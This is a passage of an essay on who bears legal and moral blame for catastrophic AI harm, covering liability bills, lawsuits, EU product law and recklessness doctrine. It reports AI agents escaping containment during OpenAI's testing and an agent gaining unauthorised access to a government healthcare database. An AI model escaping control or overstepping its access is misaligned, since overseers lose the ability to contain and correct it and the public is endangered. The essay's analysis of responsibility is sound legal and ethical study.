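The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. But courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer has to be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gives a model its instructions, so they would still have to make most of the rules.

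Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle the matter, none of which is law. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would make developers liable for defective designs and for failing to warn people, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

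Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) explains that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This would matter to a company like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI covering the test. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that, on the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate plan for catastrophic risks.

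The SAFE AI Act is mainly a regulatory bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the bill's three sponsors promise compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill would then combine regulation with liability, much as Shavell recommended.

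State legislators have considered opposite rules for almost the same disasters. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that also applies when 100 people die or suffer serious injury, or when property damage reaches $1 billion. It would protect a developer that published its safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore excuse a negligent developer from liability for a catastrophe that the Future of Life Institute would make even a careful one pay for. OpenAI could argue that the bill encourages openness, but victims would find it harder to win a lawsuit after a catastrophe than after an ordinary accident.

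California's suit against OpenAI does not depend on strict liability. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which means interfering with the public's safety or comfort. It accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards, ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and breaking its own policies. The California Attorney General also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are accusations of fault, which a court has yet to decide. The state seeks penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to remove the danger.

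The European Union is closer to strict liability. Its revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI product will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but will still have to prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court may presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive protects individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, and the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) offers states a second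 model bill that would classify it as one.

### No court after extinction

No standard of liability can make a developer pay for human extinction, because no court or plaintiff would remain. Lawsuits over smaller accidents can still help prevent extinction if those accidents share its possible causes. For example, a large award over escaped AI agents would give every developer a reason to contain its agents better. Lawsuits would do much less about a model that behaved perfectly until it was powerful enough to cause extinction, because there would be no smaller accidents to sue over.

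The law has to act in advance against a danger of that kind. Legislators could require insurance or a fee before training begins, and a court could order a developer to stop, as California has asked a court to do about OpenAI's testing. In each case, somebody has to judge how dangerous a model is before it has harmed anyone, and the developer will usually hold most of the evidence.

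## Whether developers who risk extinction are more to blame

Strict liability would make a careful developer pay for harm without blaming it. Many critics make a harsher accusation, that companies which believe their technology could kill everyone and keep building it are reckless. If so, they deserve more blame than a company that endangers people without realising it. The argument has four premises:

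1. The company believes its work carries a substantial risk of human extinction.
2. It goes ahead.
3. The risk is unjustified.
4. The company has no adequate excuse.

The usual American definition of recklessness comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. A person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would act in his situation. The code separates recklessness from negligence much as Feinberg does, by whether the person was aware of the risk.

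Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that all culpability is a form of recklessness. They hold that people are culpable when they show insufficient concern for others' interests by choosing to impose a risk for reasons too weak to justify it. The relevant risk is the one the person believes she is imposing. They would also drop the word "substantial" from the definition of recklessness, because someone who exposes a stranger to a tiny risk out of spite still shows that she doesn't care what happens to him. On this account, no fixed percentage makes a company reckless, but a company would need a very good reason to impose even a very small risk of killing eight billion people.

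### What the companies' leaders have said

The best evidence of what the companies believe is what the people who run them have said. The nonprofit groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 quote many of these statements in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026):

- In 2014 Elon Musk, who now runs SpaceX and its AI business, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In 2023 he said it could bring "civilization destruction".
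- In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".
- In April 2025 Google DeepMind warned in a paper that AI as capable as people could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity".
- In 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.
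- On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Some have been more specific about extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Musk has put the risk that AI could destroy the world as high as 20 per cent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but expected people to rally against it as it grew. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without better alignment. In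 that case, he wrote, "most people could die".

The same leaders often sound hopeful. Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived but did not mean the end of the world (Fortune, 2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. But leaders who expect a risk to turn out well still know they are taking it.

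#### Whether these statements show what a company believes

Amodei's 25 per cent covers disasters that most people would survive, so it isn't an estimate of the risk of extinction. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions that estimates also differ in their definitions and time horizons. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that percentages imply an expertise nobody has. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, likewise said that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

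These are good reasons to distrust the figures, but someone can be reckless without having an accurate estimate of the risk. A hunter who hears rustling in a bush and thinks it might be a child mustn't shoot, even though he can't calculate the probability.

The statements also come from individuals. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang 2026) explains that courts sometimes attribute the intent of senior officials to their company, and it seems reasonable to do the same with a chief executive's beliefs about the company's main business. Hubinger runs a research team, so his estimate is better evidence of what Anthropic's executives have heard than of what they believe. The evidence is weakest for Meta, because in the passage the nonprofits quote, Mark Zuckerberg says only that superhuman AI raises important concerns, including whether people can keep control of it.

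A more serious difficulty is that most of the estimates cover AI as a whole, whereas a company's recklessness depends on the risk it creates itself. Suppose the risk over the next decade is 10 per cent, and five companies each build ten models that contribute equally to it. Each model then carries a risk of about 0.2 per cent. That still amounts to 17 million expected deaths, but it is far below 10 per cent. A company may also think its current models carry almost none of the risk and later ones nearly all of it.

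### When the gamble begins

Alexander and Ferzan think a person becomes culpable only when she does something that she believes puts the risk beyond her complete control. Someone who lights a long fuse is not yet culpable if she is sure she can stamp it out. A developer could argue that training a model is not yet culpable either, because it can delete the model before releasing it.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, developers have less reason to be sure that they can contain their internal tests. The nonprofits say that OpenAI did not discover its agents' escape until days later. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A company that shares this worry can't treat containment as certain, so it may be risking other people's lives months before it releases anything.

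### The nonprofits' lawsuit

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing the five companies. The groups use the leaders' warnings as evidence that frontier AI is dangerous and that the companies know it. The warnings are much better evidence of the companies' knowledge than of the danger, because the leaders could be mistaken. The groups therefore also cite independent experts and recent incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

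The groups allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. According to Swenson, they also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work. This diversion matters because California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property.

The companies could answer that general worries about future AI don't show that the next model is unsafe. But the nonprofits want an order to stop, and they don't have to prove recklessness to get one. A judge can close a bridge that is about to collapse without deciding how much blame the engineers deserve. Even a complete victory for the nonprofits would therefore not settle how much the companies are to blame.

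### The developers' best justification

Amodei accepts part of the critics' standard. In his September essay he writes that building AI "too fast is reckless", so he disagrees with them mainly about how fast is too fast. His case for building it at all starts with its benefits. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

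To weigh those benefits against the risk, we can ask how long a delay would be worth accepting. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that the new technology would save half of them, so that for each year of delay, 30 million people die who would have been saved. Suppose also that waiting would remove the risk completely.

| Company's estimate of the risk | Deaths on average | Longest delay worth accepting |
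|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 800,000 | 10 days |
| 1 per cent | 80 million | 2 years and 8 months |
| 10 per cent | 800 million | 27 years |

If the risk of extinction is 0.01 per cent, the justification for going ahead is fairly strong. Each person's risk is about the same as an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year, and a long delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. The company would still be reckless if it ignored a precaution that took a week and removed most of the risk.

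If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, whether the company is reckless to go ahead depends on how much of that risk it could remove in the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If two years would remove three-quarters of it, waiting would save 60 million lives and lose the same number. But this count favours the company, because it gives the death of a 90-year-old patient the same weight as a child's, leaves out everyone not yet born, and ignores whether people have accepted the risk. If we correct for any of these, a company that could wait but doesn't is probably reckless.

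A 10 per cent risk of extinction far outweighs the benefits. Even if a two-year delay removed only a tenth of that risk, it would save 80 million lives and lose 60 million. Axios suggests imagining that Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hardly anyone would consider faster flights a good enough reason to build those aircraft.

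#### Being safer than rivals

A company can also use the replaceability argument, which Anthropic calls a "calculated bet" in a passage Lawfare quotes. On Alexander and Ferzan's account, a company that sincerely believes its work lowers the total risk would not be reckless, even if it were wrong, because they judge people by the risk those people believe they are imposing. The critics' best response is to question how the company came to hold such a convenient belief.

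#### Honest disagreement

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks extinction by AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A company whose leaders have studied the evidence and agree with LeCun isn't reckless in the ordinary sense, though it may be mistaken.

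A company whose leaders believe the risk is 10 per cent can't defend itself by pointing out that LeCun disagrees. If his opinion makes them less certain, it should lower their estimate, but probably not by much. If they come to think that 0.01 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely to be right, the risk they are taking, as far as they know, is the average, about 5 per cent. Uncertainty about a danger this large is therefore mostly a reason for caution.

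### Whether the companies have an excuse

A justification shows that an act was right, while an excuse makes the agent less blameworthy for a wrong act, as when someone hands over her employer's money to a robber who is threatening her child. A developer that can't justify the risk might still have an excuse.

Lawyers usually treat necessity as a justification, but companies often appeal to it as if it were an excuse. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, because freezing to death is worse than a broken lock. Under the Model Penal Code, he can't use this defence against a charge of recklessness if he got into the emergency recklessly. AI developers say they must build because others will, but the leading companies helped start the race they are now in.

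Necessity also requires that there be no better alternative. In September 2026, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for slowing down that third parties could verify. A company that refuses to negotiate can hardly say it has no alternative.

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Competitive pressure explains their behaviour better than it excuses it. Under the Model Penal Code, duress requires a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not resist. Losing customers is a much milder threat. If every other haulage firm in a town made its drivers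 work 20 hours without sleep, a firm that did the same would still be to blame, though we might blame it a little less than a firm that did so without pressure.

Developers can't use government permission as an excuse, because no official has examined a frontier model's risk of causing extinction and approved it. The Model Penal Code protects people who reasonably rely on official permission that turns out to be invalid. For example, a driver shouldn't get a ticket for parking where a police officer told her to. Swenson reports that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves and that Congress has stopped short of regulating AI, but leaving companies unsupervised isn't the same as approving what they do.

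Anthropic would find it particularly hard to argue that following the rules is enough, because it thinks the rules are too weak. In June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation" and compared AI to planes and drugs, which can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly.

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. People have told him that it may need repairs, which would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence and puts aside his doubts about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought him guilty of the passengers' deaths despite his sincerity, because he had no right to believe the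 ship was safe on the evidence he had.

Alexander and Ferzan can blame the shipowner for stifling his doubts, if he chose to do so while he still thought the ship might be unsafe, but not for letting it sail, since by then he sees no risk. Much the same worry applies to AI companies. A company that hopes to sell shares for a fortune has strong incentives to believe that its models are safe, or that its rivals are worse, and it should be suspicious if its researchers always reach the conclusion its investors want.

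Sincerely believing that a risk is morally acceptable is an even weaker excuse. A driver who honestly thinks his time matters more than pedestrians' lives shows the lack of concern for others that Alexander and Ferzan consider culpable.

### Why a company that warns can seem guiltier than one that denies

Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One announces that its model has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the other says there is nothing to fear. The first company seems reckless by its own admission, while the second may be merely negligent. Alexander and Ferzan don't think negligence is culpable, so they might have to say the second company deserves no blame.

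Public reactions have been similar. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's estimate for either a blunder or a way of marketing Anthropic before it sold shares. Newport goes further and calls the warning a threat in his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If judges and the public punish candour, lawyers will advise executives to keep their fears to themselves, and everyone else will know less about the danger.

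Distinguishing what a company believes from what it says solves part of the puzzle. A warning reveals that a company knows about a danger, but the company would know about it even if it kept quiet. If the second company privately shares the first one's estimate, it is just as reckless and is also deceiving the people it endangers. This is a realistic possibility. Coxon wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Amodei accused his own industry of something similar on television that week, saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

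The second company might instead believe its denial because it has avoided finding out. Criminal lawyers call this wilful blindness. A traveller who agrees to carry a stranger's suitcase through customs for $5,000, and takes care not to open it, can't escape conviction by saying he never saw the drugs. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to deliberately avoid learning of it.

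A company that puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent can still be reckless, because recklessness requires only awareness of a risk. The requirement of high probability, which the company would not meet, is for treating someone as if he knew a fact. If the company cancels a test because it suspects what the test would find, it is aware of a risk and is choosing to ignore it. It is then about as culpable as the company that issued the warning, and possibly more so, because its ignorance also prevents anyone from reducing the danger.

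The second company may instead have looked carefully, listened to its critics and honestly concluded that the danger was negligible. In that case, it seems less to blame than the first, even if it turns out to be wrong. We also blame a doctor less for a careful misdiagnosis than for giving a drug she believes will probably kill the patient.

A warning can reduce a company's blame if it helps people protect themselves, for example by giving legislators time to act, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable. A man who shouts "look out" before shooting arrows across a park has done better than one who shoots without warning, but he still shouldn't shoot, especially if nobody can leave the park.

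### If the gamble comes off

Suppose two companies on separate planets train identical models, each knowing that its model has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone on its planet. One model cures most diseases, and the other kills everyone. Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck, because the companies made the same choice and only the outcomes differ.

Clifford thought luck made no difference to guilt. If the shipowner's vessel had arrived safely, he wrote, the man "would not have been innocent, he would only have been not found out". Alexander and Ferzan agree that results don't affect how much blame people deserve. But results do affect legal punishment. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly killing someone is manslaughter, with a maximum sentence of ten years, while recklessly endangering someone who survives carries a maximum of one year.

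The law's position is easier to defend as a view about what people must answer for than as a view about how much they are to blame. Of two equally reckless drivers, only the one who kills a child has to face the child's parents, but he cared no less about the children in the street than the other driver did. If blame depends on how an agent treated other people's interests when it acted, the two companies are equally to blame.

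The usual reason for waiting to see what happens before blaming a company also doesn't apply to extinction, because no one would survive to assign blame. People can blame a company for risking extinction only before they know the result or after the company has been lucky. If good luck cancelled the blame, people could never justly blame a company once they knew the result.

Survivors may also conclude too much from surviving. Suppose people think, before a model is trained, that a 1 per cent risk of extinction and a 10 per cent risk are equally likely. If everyone survives, the probability that the risk was 10 per cent falls only from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent, because survival was very likely either way. A company that says afterwards "we were right, it was safe" has little more evidence than it had before.

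In *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice to Gauguin himself, though the family might still have a just complaint. A developer whose model cured cancer could likewise say that its gamble had paid off, and millions of patients would be grateful. They could still object to the risk it took with their lives, just as a passenger can be glad that a drunk taxi driver got him to the airport on time and still report the driver.
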